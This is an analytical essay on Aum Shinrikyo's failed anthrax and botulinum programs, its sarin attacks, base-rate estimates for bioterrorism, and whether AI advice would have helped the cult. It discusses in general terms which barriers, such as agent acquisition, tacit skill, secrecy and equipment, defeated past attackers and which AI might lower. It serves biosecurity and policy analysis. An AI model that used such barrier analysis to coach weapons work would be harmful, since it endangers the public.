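# Aum Shinrikyo's Failed Biological Weapons Program as Evidence on AI and Bioterrorism

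## What the cult attempted and why it failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, tried between 1990 and 1995 to kill large numbers of people with anthrax and with botulinum toxin, a bacterial nerve poison. As far as anyone knows, it harmed nobody with either. It did kill people with sarin, a chemical nerve agent, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, a 2011 brief by the nonproliferation scholar Philipp Bleek, called the cult's biological weapons program the most extensive then known by any non-state group.

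Both sides of the debate over AI and bioterrorism now cite that failure. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on what assessments of AI risk leave out, describes Aum as a rich and well-staffed group that lacked practical laboratory skill, which suggests that better advice would have changed little. Others think the cult needed an expert adviser, and that AI can now be one.

Four terms recur in this dispute. *Uplift* is how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than without it. A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. Forecasters use it as a starting point for estimating the next case. *Explicit knowledge* is knowledge that one person can write down and another can follow. *Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people gain by doing the work and that is hard to put into writing. Bleek's example is riding a bicycle, because a textbook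 is little help to someone who has not yet learned to balance.

### From yoga studio to nerve gas

The fullest account of the cult's weapons programs is Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, who led the study, had been US Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton. A second edition came out in English and Japanese in December 2012, and the history below draws mainly on the Japanese text, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), *オウム真理教*.

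Aum began in 1984 as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, was a partly blind acupuncturist who later renamed himself Shoko Asahara. The cult had about 4,000 members by the end of 1989 and, by Bleek's figures, about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Asahara preached a coming apocalypse. He first taught that his followers were to avert it, later that only they would survive it, and finally that they were to bring it about.

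The first victims were people connected to the cult. In 1988 the leaders hid a follower's accidental drowning, and the next year they strangled a member who knew about it and wanted to leave. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. When Asahara decided to have Sakamoto killed, he asked his lieutenants what the most powerful poison was. One of them answered botulinum, but the cult had none, so the killers used other means.

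Three months later, in February 1990, the cult ran 25 candidates in the parliamentary election, spent about $7 million and won no seats. Asahara received 1,783 votes out of roughly half a million. He had reasoned before the election that losing would be a divine sign to go ahead with his plans for destruction, and soon after the defeat he ordered four of his lieutenants to obtain botulinum.

That same year, cult members released large volumes of what they believed was toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Asahara summoned his followers to a three-day seminar on a southern island, where they would be safe from the expected disaster. About 1,000 people attended, and many of them took vows there. The releases caused no disaster, and nobody outside the cult noticed the attempted attacks.

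In the autumn of 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid, so it dismantled its weapons facilities. It resumed biological work in 1992, this time with anthrax, and in the summer of 1993 it released material from one of its buildings in Tokyo. Neighbors complained of the smell. Police took samples, but Bleek notes that nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Further releases in the city also hurt no one. The cult then returned to botulinum for attacks on individuals and on a subway station. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* lists the 1993 attempts as failures too.

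By then the cult's chemists had made sarin. On June 27, 1994, cult members released the gas in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, according to the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *その他の凶悪事件*. The Tokyo subway attack of March 20, 1995 killed 13. The usual figure for the injured in that attack, 6,252, consists mostly of people who sought compensation. Danzig and colleagues think that probably only a few hundred had serious physical injuries.

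The number of biological attacks Aum made depends on how they are counted. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's personal doctor and a participant in both weapons programs, explained the problem to Danzig in a letter. In 1990 the group had sprayed its liquid some 20 to 40 times, which could be called 20 to 40 attacks, a single series, or no attack at all, since the liquid turned out not to be a poison. The CNAS team counted six targets for biological agents and eleven for chemical ones. Anyone who uses Aum to estimate a base rate first has to choose what counts as an attack.

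### Where the account comes from

For years nobody had asked the cult's members about the biological program in any detail. Japanese investigators were building murder cases involving sarin. Danzig told VICE that the debate about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction after September 11, 2001 struck him as hypothetical, even though Aum had actually tried to use such weapons. He hoped that his background in national security would persuade Japanese officials to forward a request for interviews, and it did. Such access was rare. *A Pivotal Year*, a journalist's retrospective on the case, describes how tightly Japan restricts contact with prisoners on death row. Even exchanging letters with them can be impossible.

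The second edition lists 25 interviews between April 2008 and May 2012, all in Tokyo, along with dozens of letters. Twenty of the interviews were with just two men, Nakagawa and the chemist Masami Tsuchiya. Prison rules limited sessions to half an hour at first and later to an hour, and prohibited recording. Only two members of the interview team spoke Japanese. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological program, would not talk to the team, and the rules for condemned prisoners would have prevented it anyway. An assassin had killed Hideo Murai, the cult's science chief, in 1995 during the police investigation.

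The chief chemist gave an account of the chemical program, but the accounts of the biological program come from a doctor who saw parts of it and from letters by Kenichi Hirose, a physicist who had worked under Endo. Both men wrote or spoke more than fifteen years after the first releases, and they had an obvious motive to say that they had only followed orders. The team considered this and found them credible on the whole, because their criminal convictions were long settled, they often accepted blame, and their accounts of how orders were passed down matched what others had reported.

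Testimony of this kind is good evidence of who gave orders, what the members believed they were making, how they treated one another and what they did when something went wrong. It is much weaker evidence of what was in the tanks, because the witnesses did not know. Some of the numbers are also uncertain. The team's estimate that the cult made 450 metric tons of liquid in 1990 is extrapolated from a participant's memories, which Bleek, who had worked on the early stages of the team's project, suggests treating with caution.

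The team was open about all this. In the eighth of ten points in the first edition's "Summary of Observations", which Benjamin Wittes reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), it warned that even a retrospective assessment is "difficult and burdened with gaps and uncertainties". Within eighteen months, after more interviews, the team used the second edition to withdraw its earlier view that the cult's sarin factory had produced small amounts of the agent, and concluded that all of it had come from laboratory work. The biological program is less well documented than the chemical one, so findings about it deserve even more caution. The US National Academies' *International Case Studies* (2024) held that there was still no comprehensive account of Aum's activities. Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in July 2018, and Mori's *The Aum Shinrikyō Executions and a Society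 in Denial* names both Nakagawa and Hirose among the dead, so the main witnesses can no longer help fill the gaps.

### Why the biological weapons harmed no one

The attacks most likely failed because the cult never had a harmful agent to release. For anthrax, this is nearly documented. Scientists who later analyzed material from the 1993 release found a harmless form of the bacterium, and cult members who apparently inhaled the material reported no illness. Writers can only guess why the cult was working with a harmless form. They have proposed bungling, a deliberate trial run and sabotage, and the CNAS team added another theory that Bleek finds plausible but speculative.

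There is no such laboratory finding for botulinum, but the indirect evidence suggests that the cult's product was not toxic. One member fell into a tank of it, nearly drowned, and showed no symptoms. Nakagawa's tests on mice showed no toxic effect, although some of the mice died, which he felt left room for doubt. The CNAS team lists five possible faults, from the starting material to the final release, and says that several or all of them may have contributed. Bleek considers failure at the first stage the most likely explanation. On anthrax, Danzig and colleagues concede that neither they nor the cult's leaders know whether Endo once had something dangerous and lost it, kept it but could not grow it, or never had it.

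Endo's training is another part of the explanation. He did not have a doctorate, though he is sometimes credited with one. According to the judgment that sentenced him to death, which the Courts of Japan (2002) publish with the names removed, he graduated in veterinary medicine in March 1984, took a master's course, obtained a veterinary license, and entered a doctoral program in medicine in April 1986. He gave up his studies in November 1988 to join the cult full time. Bleek's statement that Endo "conducted PhD studies" is accurate but easy to misread as saying that he finished them.

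Endo's missing degree probably mattered less than his field. He had been doing genetic research related to AIDS at a virus research center in Kyoto, but both of the cult's chosen agents came from bacteria. The CNAS team judged that his knowledge of bacteria was more conceptual than practical. Attributing part of the failure to his background in virology is a reasonable judgment, but only the background itself is documented.

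The equipment was poor, and the testimony about it is detailed. The cult preferred to build its own, partly from secrecy and ideology and perhaps partly from thrift. Its machines clogged, overheated and caught fire. One member said a pump for the anthrax release "spouted like a whale", and two recalled contamination in the botulinum product. These problems would matter a great deal if the cult had a working agent, but if it had none, the program would have failed even with good equipment.

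The cult checked its results with tests on mice but never got a clear answer, and by Bleek's account it went ahead with the 1990 releases despite the tests. After each failure the leaders disagreed about the reason, with Endo blaming the spraying equipment and others blaming the bacteria. Because the program was secret, they could not get a second opinion from anyone outside the circle.

That circle was very small. About a dozen senior members did the important work themselves, including driving the trucks. Danzig and colleagues describe a group with ample money, good access to published information and little trouble buying what it wanted, but a severe shortage of suitable people. When it needed a bacteriologist, Aum chose the closest match among its trusted believers rather than advertising the job, as a company or government laboratory would have done.

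Rank made this worse, because Endo's high standing in the cult kept his program going despite its failures. He owed that standing to his religious status and his talent for raising money. He had proposed the "blood initiation", in which new recruits paid thousands of dollars to drink a vial of Asahara's blood. Leaders also embellished the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a report from the study's launch. Asahara demanded attacks at short notice and kept changing course. The cult worked on botulinum in 1990, had dropped it by 1991, and later resumed with anthrax. The CNAS team points out that changing organisms practically means starting again. The accounts of secrecy, rank and haste rest on the recollections of several insiders, but the team inferred that these factors caused the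 failure.

William Rosenau's *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) reached a similar view ten years earlier, without the prison interviews. He argued that obtaining a virulent agent and spreading it were both much harder than alarmed commentary had suggested. He also thought that cults may be the organizations least suited to such work, because a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent atmosphere is bad for scientific judgment. The later testimony mostly supports him. The CNAS team sounds more worried than Rosenau. It was struck by how often the cult tried again, and its tenth observation is that failures like these may be "less a source of comfort than a warning".

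Bleek concludes that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes, each sufficient by itself. Bleek thinks the cult would probably have struggled to grow a harmful agent even if it had obtained one. If it had succeeded in growing the agent, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves. And even if they had escaped harm, their methods of release were so crude that few outsiders, if any, would have fallen ill.

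This is persuasive, but some steps are better supported than others. There is good evidence that the cult lacked a harmful agent and that its releases were crude. Explanations of the steps in between are conjecture, because the cult never had a working agent with which to test them. The causes were also linked. An underqualified man in charge, a lack of outside opinion and a leader in a hurry would each have caused trouble at several stages, so counting the obstacles separately makes the failure look more certain than it was. Bleek concedes that Aum's troubles owed as much to its bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be less inept.

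### Why the chemical program killed

The cult made a nerve agent that worked, with the same leader, money and obsession with secrecy as its biological program. This contrast is the closest the case comes to a controlled comparison, and it is the first of the CNAS report's ten observations.

Tsuchiya's skill explains part of the difference. He had a master's degree in chemistry and was unusually good at it. The National Academies say that Aum's chemical expertise was exceptional for a terrorist group, and that making so much nerve agent would ordinarily require a state's backing. But Danzig and colleagues think four more general factors also contributed.

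The most important factor is the kind of knowledge each field requires. Tsuchiya learned what he needed mainly from the scientific literature. Endo also relied on the literature, but it was not enough. The team likens biological production to a craft, a sport or a foreign language, which people can learn only partly by reading. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the launch, whereas a trained chemist can "follow the recipe". The other three factors are more mundane. More engineers know how to scale up chemical production than biological production. Chemical ingredients have ordinary commercial uses, so buying them attracts less notice. And a chemist can quickly find out how strong a product is, while living organisms are hard to assess and may change or weaken in storage. The cult broadly knew what it had in its chemical stores but never knew this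 about its biological ones.

Because the evidence comes from one group with two programs, nobody can say how much of the gap between the programs was due to the science and how much to Tsuchiya. If the cult had recruited a gifted bacteriologist and a mediocre chemist, its results might have been different. The team's explanation fits the facts and agrees with what Bleek and Rosenau concluded about the difficulty of biological work, but the case is not enough to test it.

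The chemical program also struggled. Many of its attacks failed, accidents poisoned the cult's own members, and the factory meant to produce sarin by the ton never worked. The cult destroyed its sarin stock early in 1995 because it feared discovery, and the sarin it used on the subway was a weak batch that members had hurriedly made as a police raid approached. Danzig's team believes that a purer product or a better release would have killed many more people. Nakagawa told them that the cult would have achieved mass production given a few more years.

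According to Fumihiro Joyu, a former leader whom Danzig interviewed in 2008, the contrast led Asahara to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting time on biology.

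## What one failure says about the odds

To estimate a probability from the Aum case, a forecaster has to count it alongside other cases. The past cases the forecaster chooses as comparable are the *reference class*, and their number is the denominator of the base rate. The choice is not obvious for bioterrorism, and defensible choices give base rates from a small fraction of one percent to one half.

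### Counting every attack

The broadest count comes from *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a January 2024 RAND report by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. They found that 36 of the 209,706 attacks recorded worldwide over 50 years in the Global Terrorism Database were biological. The median death toll in those 36 attacks was zero and the mean was 0.25, which works out to nine deaths in all.

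RAND prints biological attacks' share of the total as 0.0001 percent, but 36 divided by 209,706 is about 0.017 percent, or one attack in roughly 5,800. The printed number is probably the proportion, 0.00017, cut to four decimal places and mistakenly labeled a percentage. The error makes biological attacks look about 170 times rarer than they were.

Even the corrected figure measures only how seldom terrorists use biological weapons, not how often a serious attempt succeeds. Nearly all the attacks in the denominator used bombs, guns or other ordinary means. If the number of these conventional attacks doubled, the biological share would fall by almost half, but a cult with a laboratory would be no less likely to succeed. A list of attacks also leaves out programs that ended before anyone attacked. The number of biological attacks also depends on how they are counted, and counting each of Aum's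 20 to 40 sprayings in 1990 separately could roughly double it.

Mouton and colleagues cite the count as evidence that biological attacks are inherently difficult. The count fits that explanation, but it would be much the same if most terrorists had never wanted to try. One reason they might not want to is that terrorists tend to stay with easy, reliable methods, as the national security analyst Peter Bergen points out in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 2026 article for CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The gunman who attacked an Orlando nightclub in 2016 had no training from any terrorist group, but he killed 49 people, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters of 2001.

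### Counting serious attempts

A narrower class would contain only non-state efforts to make biological agents and spread them through the air. Bleek knew of just two. One was Aum's, and the other was the mailing of anthrax letters to American journalists and members of Congress in the autumn of 2001, which killed five people.

It is debatable whether the 2001 anthrax letters count as a case of non-state bioterrorism. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, sent them alone. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested that conclusion. If the FBI was right, the sender acted without a government's approval but used skills and facilities that a government had supplied. Leitenberg (2018), a longtime scholar of biological weapons, complains in his skeptical survey *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction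 (WMD) Terrorism* that few analysts mention the case when they discuss terrorists. He considers it extremely important for judging what to expect.

The 2001 anthrax letters are relevant to whether one skilled person, without a cult's money or manpower, can kill people with a biological weapon, but not to whether outsiders can build one from scratch.

In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in a small Oregon city, hoping to keep voters at home during a local election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. The attack harmed far more people than anything in Aum's biological program, but the group was not attempting mass murder and did not use an airborne weapon.

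Al-Qaeda did want to kill on a large scale. By Leitenberg's account, it made a "mildly serious" effort in Afghanistan before 2001 but got no results. It paid a microbiologist to buy supplies, without success, and gave the laboratory work to a man whose experience was in routine medical testing. The effort belongs in a count of biological weapons programs, even though it led to no attack because al-Qaeda never had an agent to release. The American invasion cut the effort short, so the case is incomplete.

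A count of known programs probably overstates the rate of success. An attack that kills many people is hard to miss, while a group that fails and gives up may never be noticed.

### The arithmetic of very few cases

With one case or two, simple division gives useless answers. Aum failed once out of once, which would put the chance of success at zero. A standard remedy is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. It estimates the chance that the next trial will succeed as

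(successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

For Aum alone, with no successes in one trial, the rule gives 1/3. If we add the anthrax letters and define success as killing large numbers of people, there are no successes in two trials, and the rule gives 1/4.

These estimates are very imprecise. The rule assumes a *uniform prior*, meaning that the forecaster treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before seeing any evidence. After a single failure, the probability that the true rate is above some value *p* is then (1 − *p*)². Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a *p* of about 0.78, so the forecaster can be 95 percent confident only that the success rate is below about 78 percent.

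The definition of success matters as much as the choice of cases. The table applies the rule to all four programs.

| Case | Made someone ill | Killed someone | Killed large numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshee poisonings, 1984 | Yes | No | No |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–95 | No | No | No |
| Al-Qaeda, before 2002 | No | No | No |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Successes | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
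| Laplace's estimate for the next attempt | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Bergen lists plotters in Britain, Germany and India who hoped to use ricin, a toxin from castor beans, but never managed an attack. Counting these three cases as serious attempts would lower the last figure from 1/6 to 1/9.

Aum's attacks amount to something much closer to one failure than to 40. Counting them separately would give a chance of success of 1/8 for six biological targets, or 1/42 for 40 sprayings, but the rule assumes that the trials are independent and share the same unknown chance of success. If the cult never had a harmful agent, every spraying was bound to fail for the same reason.

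The estimate depends mostly on the prior. With no cases, Laplace's rule gives an attempt a 1/2 chance of success, and Aum's failure only lowers that to 1/3. It would take 98 failures in a row to reach 1 percent. A forecaster who started at 1 percent, using a prior of the same general type but weighted toward low rates, would move to about 0.99 percent after Aum. So Aum's failure gives people who already disagreed about bioterrorism little reason to agree.

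To turn any of these figures into an annual risk, a forecaster also needs to know how often people try. Four known programs in about four decades is one every ten years. At a success rate of 1/6, that would mean a mass killing roughly once in 60 years, or 1.7 percent a year. This estimate is too unreliable to take seriously, because it comes mostly from the assumption that every success rate was equally likely to begin with.

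### A reassuring precedent or a lucky escape

People who find the Aum case reassuring argue that if a rich and determined group with scientists among its leaders failed at bioterrorism, weaker groups will fail too. Bleek partly agrees. He thinks the cult's struggles show that bioterrorism is harder than many people make it sound, but he warns against generalizing from one case, especially one this odd. Leitenberg goes further. Looking back over about 25 years, he rated the threat of bioterrorism as very low, and he said Aum and al-Qaeda both failed because neither had a dangerous agent or people competent to work with one.

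The weak point in this argument is that it judges which groups are "weaker" than Aum by their money, numbers and determination. Aum had plenty of all three but lacked a suitable bacteriologist. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, one man with the right training killed five people, whereas Aum, with millions of dollars, killed no one with biological weapons. A smaller and poorer group that included such a person could be more dangerous than Aum, although very few people have that training.

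Danzig drew a different lesson, comparing the world's position to Russian roulette at the launch of his team's study. Fox News quoted him as saying that terrorists can go on firing blanks "and then one of the chambers turns out to be loaded." An announcement by CNAS (2011) quoted a similar line from the study: "Many chambers in the gun prove to be harmless, but some chambers are loaded."

As a point about probability, it is sound to say that one failure reveals little about the odds. If a player spins the cylinder before each pull, a six-chamber revolver with one bullet has a 40 percent chance of not firing in five pulls, so a short run of luck is poor evidence that the gun is empty. Similarly, suppose a skeptic gives a program like Aum's a 5 percent chance of success and a more worried observer gives it 50 percent. The skeptic put the chance of failure at 95 percent and the other observer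 put it at 50 percent, so Aum's failure favors the skeptic by a ratio of 1.9 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now be about 66 percent confident in the skeptic, which is a real but modest shift.

The comparison to Russian roulette leaves the number of chambers unknown, and Danzig did not offer one. It also implies that groups keep trying. Aum did, and Bleek concludes from its persistence that failed attacks may be a warning of better ones to come, so authorities should respond firmly to a group's early and lesser crimes. But few other groups have followed. Writing in 2018, Leitenberg could name hardly any organization that seemed likely to try, and he thought even al-Qaeda and Islamic State were probably too diminished by then.

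Danzig was talking about weapons of mass destruction in general, and Aum's one success came from sarin, a chemical weapon. That success is much stronger evidence that a persistent group may eventually find *some* way to kill than that it will eventually succeed with biology.

### Whether the precedent still holds

Bergen's September 2026 article uses the same sarin attack to make nearly the opposite point, as part of explaining why American fears after September 11, 2001 were excessive. He argues that Bush administration officials might have been more skeptical about al-Qaeda's prospects if they had known that Aum, which had recruited scientists and had enormous sums of money, killed only 13 people with its nerve agent in a crowded, enclosed subway. He considers the nerve agent a weapon of mass disruption. He does not discuss the cult's germ program, which would have supported his argument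 better. Danzig's team, by contrast, thought the subway toll was so low only because the batch was weak and the release was crude.

Bergen then argues that AI and synthetic biology (engineering living things, including by writing new genetic sequences) may lower the barriers that defeated earlier terrorists. He says terrorists are often well educated. He and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had been to university, and that over half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject. He also cites Stanford scientists' announcement in August 2026 that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none dangerous to people. He concedes that such work is still highly complex and needs special laboratories.

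In base-rate terms, Bergen argues that attempts before and after these technologies belong to different reference classes. That is reasonable, but it justifies more uncertainty and is not in itself evidence that the risk is high. Without the old cases, a forecaster has only a prior. Bergen fills the gap partly by noting that this time the alarm comes from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. This argument is weak because those leaders also have commercial and political interests.

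### Asking forecasters

When there are too few cases to count, researchers can ask experts to estimate the odds, but the track record is not encouraging. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) recounts a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. Insurgents in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the explosions caused the deaths, and the mass-casualty attack that many people feared did not happen.

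The largest study of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 "superforecasters", people who had done very well in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability by early 2026, and again with safeguards in place.

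The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent without assuming any particular advance in AI. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The superforecasters gave similar answers. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent. This fell to 0.4 percent if developers kept their models closed and hard to misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

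Most of the participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied a risk of 1.5 percent once that had happened. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the institute later put a similar question to 77 forecasters, the median was again 0.3 percent. It fell to 0.2 percent among those who answered again after a laboratory trial had found that AI gave novices no significant benefit. Asked to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the forecasters gave a median of 0.7 percent. The panels and the wording differed, so the two surveys are not a clean before-and-after comparison. Still, people do not always react to news as they predicted they would.

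To rely less on overall impressions, Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, broke the risk into parts, such as how many people have the skills, how many of them would try in a given year, how many the authorities would stop, and how often a released virus would spread. He estimated each part from past cases, comparable events in other fields and expert opinion. He put the chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group at 0.15 percent a year, rising to 1.0 percent if AI could coach people through both laboratory work and planning. Eleven outside reviewers gave median estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 percent. Righetti's 90 percent range for the higher figure runs from 0.15 to 13 percent.

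Aum's failure bears only indirectly on these estimates. Botulism does not pass from person to person and anthrax hardly ever does, so the cult could not have started an epidemic even with a working weapon. The forecasters' question also covered more than terrorism, since "human-caused" included laboratory accidents, at least in the later survey. The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. Before learning the trial's result, a quarter of Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high.

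## Whether AI advice would have changed the outcome

Nobody can test whether a chatbot would have helped Endo's laboratory, so people on both sides of the debate have to imagine it. Their conclusions depend on which of the cult's failings they think good advice would have fixed.

### A missing piece of information

Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, argued in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) that large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, would mainly make existing knowledge accessible to more people. One of his examples was Endo, who according to one theory misunderstood something basic about botulinum. Sandbrink suggested that a chatbot could have corrected him, but acknowledged that Aum had also failed for other reasons.

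Sandbrink's claim about anthrax was bolder. Endo could not get a laboratory procedure to work, even with published instructions. Sandbrink called this a key reason for the failure and thought an AI assistant might have helped him complete it. That claim is too definite, since Danzig and colleagues could not establish whether Endo ever had a dangerous form of anthrax.

RAND described the failure in similar terms. *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), a RAND newsletter item about a preliminary study, raised the possibility that attacks that once failed for lack of knowledge could succeed with AI. In the full report, Mouton and colleagues wrote that Aum's attempt failed because of "a lack of understanding of the bacterium."

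It is unclear which bacterium Mouton and colleagues meant. Their sentence is about botulinum, but its endnote cites a paper on the 1993 anthrax release before the CNAS study. They also do not mention the broken machines, the unheeded tests on mice, Endo's protected rank or Asahara's deadlines. By "understanding" they could mean a fact that Endo might have looked up, or the feel for growing bacteria that Danzig thought people get only from practice. A chatbot can supply the fact, but it is much less clear that it can supply the feel. The sentence was only background in a RAND report about something else, but it makes the failure sound like just the kind of problem that AI solves.

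*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that groups similar to Aum could achieve "far more devastating results" with AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper describes the sarin attack as the work of a cult with "limited expertise", then discusses engineered diseases that might spread worldwide.

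The sarin attack is a poor starting point for that argument. Aum's expertise in chemistry was exceptional for a terrorist group, according to the National Academies, and a contagious engineered disease would be a far more ambitious project than anything the cult tried. The cult's failed biological program is the obvious place to test the claim made by Hendrycks and his co-authors, but they never mention it.

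### Carrying the advice through

If the cult had had a capable chatbot in 1990 that would help with its work, its scientists would probably have used it eagerly, because they already relied heavily on published work. Endo could not have asked about a mistake he did not know he was making, but Sandbrink points out that a chatbot, unlike a search engine, can raise matters the user never thought to ask about.

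AI advice would also have had to be correct to change the outcome. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs warns that AI-generated laboratory instructions can contain critical errors that a non-expert would miss. Sandbrink expected such errors to decrease as models improved, and by 2025 one model had matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Errors are therefore a weaker reason than they were to doubt that AI would help, though a novice still has to take its advice on trust.

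The record gives the least reason to think that anyone would have acted on good advice. The cult went ahead with its 1990 releases despite the results of its own tests on mice. If a chatbot had told Endo his product was worthless, he would have had reasons to ignore it, including his status, his pride and a leader who wanted results quickly. But some of Endo's colleagues suspected something was wrong with the bacteria and had no expert to back them up. With a chatbot's support, they might have won the argument, or at least got Asahara to ask harder questions.

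Finally, AI advice would have changed the outcome only if it had corrected the mistake that caused the failure. Bleek thinks the botulinum effort most likely failed at its first stage. If he is right, a better understanding of the later stages would still have left the cult with the same harmless liquid.

The debate gives little attention to the possibility that advice could have made Aum more dangerous without making its biological program any more likely to succeed. A candid adviser might have told Asahara in 1990 that biological weapons were a poor choice for a group like his. The cult reached much the same conclusion by trial and error, and its chemists went on to kill people.

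### Whether the cult "had experts"

Marshall and Juelich (2026) make the fullest recent case for taking AI seriously as a bioterrorism risk. War on the Rocks, a national security website, published their article on November 20, and the Russian newspaper *Zavtra* ran a translation ten days later. Marshall and Juelich were responding to the reassuring reading of Aum's failure, which they had heard repeatedly from law enforcement officers and security specialists.

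Marshall and Juelich reply that this treats expertise as a single thing that a group either has or lacks. Endo's mismatched training is one of their examples. A weapons program also requires several sciences and more than one kind of engineering, and one person is unlikely to know them all. Endo gave important tasks to members with no training in biology, and members without the necessary engineering skills improvised the equipment. The group once considered buying commercial equipment, but delivery would have taken two months, so Asahara told his followers to build their own.

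In their account, al-Qaeda made a similar mistake. Its leaders hoped that hiring a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to start a program. The microbiologist they found complained that he lacked staff, time and resources, and was unwilling to do any of the laboratory work himself.

Marshall and Juelich's more original argument is that Aum's organization also held it back. Drawing on Danzig's interviews, they say that secrecy and rank kept the cult from making good use even of the knowledge it had, and that rivalry rewarded leaders for using a weapon before anyone had properly checked it. They think AI could ease these obstacles as well as the technical ones. They cite Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, as evidence that extremists already use AI this way.

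The argument that AI advice would have helped Aum is strongest on secrecy, which had kept the cult from looking for a bacteriologist outside the group. Aum could have consulted a chatbot without vetting or initiating anyone, although the company running it might have been able to read the conversations. Sandbrink argued in 2023 that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret held back the Soviet and Iraqi programs, so AI that let a few people do the work of many would help covert groups in particular.

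The argument is weaker for hierarchy. A junior member could have used a chatbot to check Endo's claims, but someone in authority would still have had to listen. Endo could just as easily have used it to write more convincing excuses. As for haste, Asahara already knew that waiting two months would get him better equipment, and he refused to wait.

Marshall and Juelich also object to separating chatbots too sharply from the specialized AI tools that scientists use to design proteins and other molecules, because chatbots can now operate such tools. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects the same shift in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Although this may matter a good deal for future attackers, it would have mattered little to Aum, which was trying to make well-known agents and did not need to design new ones.

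### What advice does not supply

Sandbrink took his story about Endo's misunderstanding from *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programs. Her book is also one of the skeptics' main sources. She argues that a lack of expertise and organization usually holds weapons programs back, and that materials and written information do not make up for it. On this view, a well-run laboratory with experienced staff would have caught Endo's mistake, and a group without one would have gone on to make others even if this one had been corrected.

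The article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs applies similar reasoning to AI. Even flawless instructions provide only explicit knowledge, not laboratory skill or the experience to adjust to local conditions. Experts can make better use of the instructions but still have to check the results in the laboratory. Mouton and colleagues cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng's observation that planning how to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one.

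The strength of this objection depends on which sort of tacit knowledge is missing. Sandbrink distinguishes bodily skill, such as handling a pipette, from small adjustments that people could write down but seldom do, and from knowledge spread across specialists in different fields. He expects AI assistants to help little with bodily skill and more with the other two. Endo had worked in a research laboratory, so he presumably already had the bodily skill. If tacit knowledge was his problem, it was probably of the sorts that Sandbrink thinks AI could help with. Aum is therefore a weaker example for the skeptics than a group of complete beginners would be.

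The cult most likely never had a harmful agent, however, and a conversation with an AI cannot produce one. Sandbrink himself wants the law to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, because that is a point where someone with a plan has to obtain physical material.

Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, stresses in Transformer that having the skill to use a biological weapon is different from wanting to use one. Aum had plenty of intent, but intent determines how many groups get as far as Aum did. Most people with the relevant training have no wish to kill anyone. Sandbrink worries, however, that more people may try if AI makes the work look easier.

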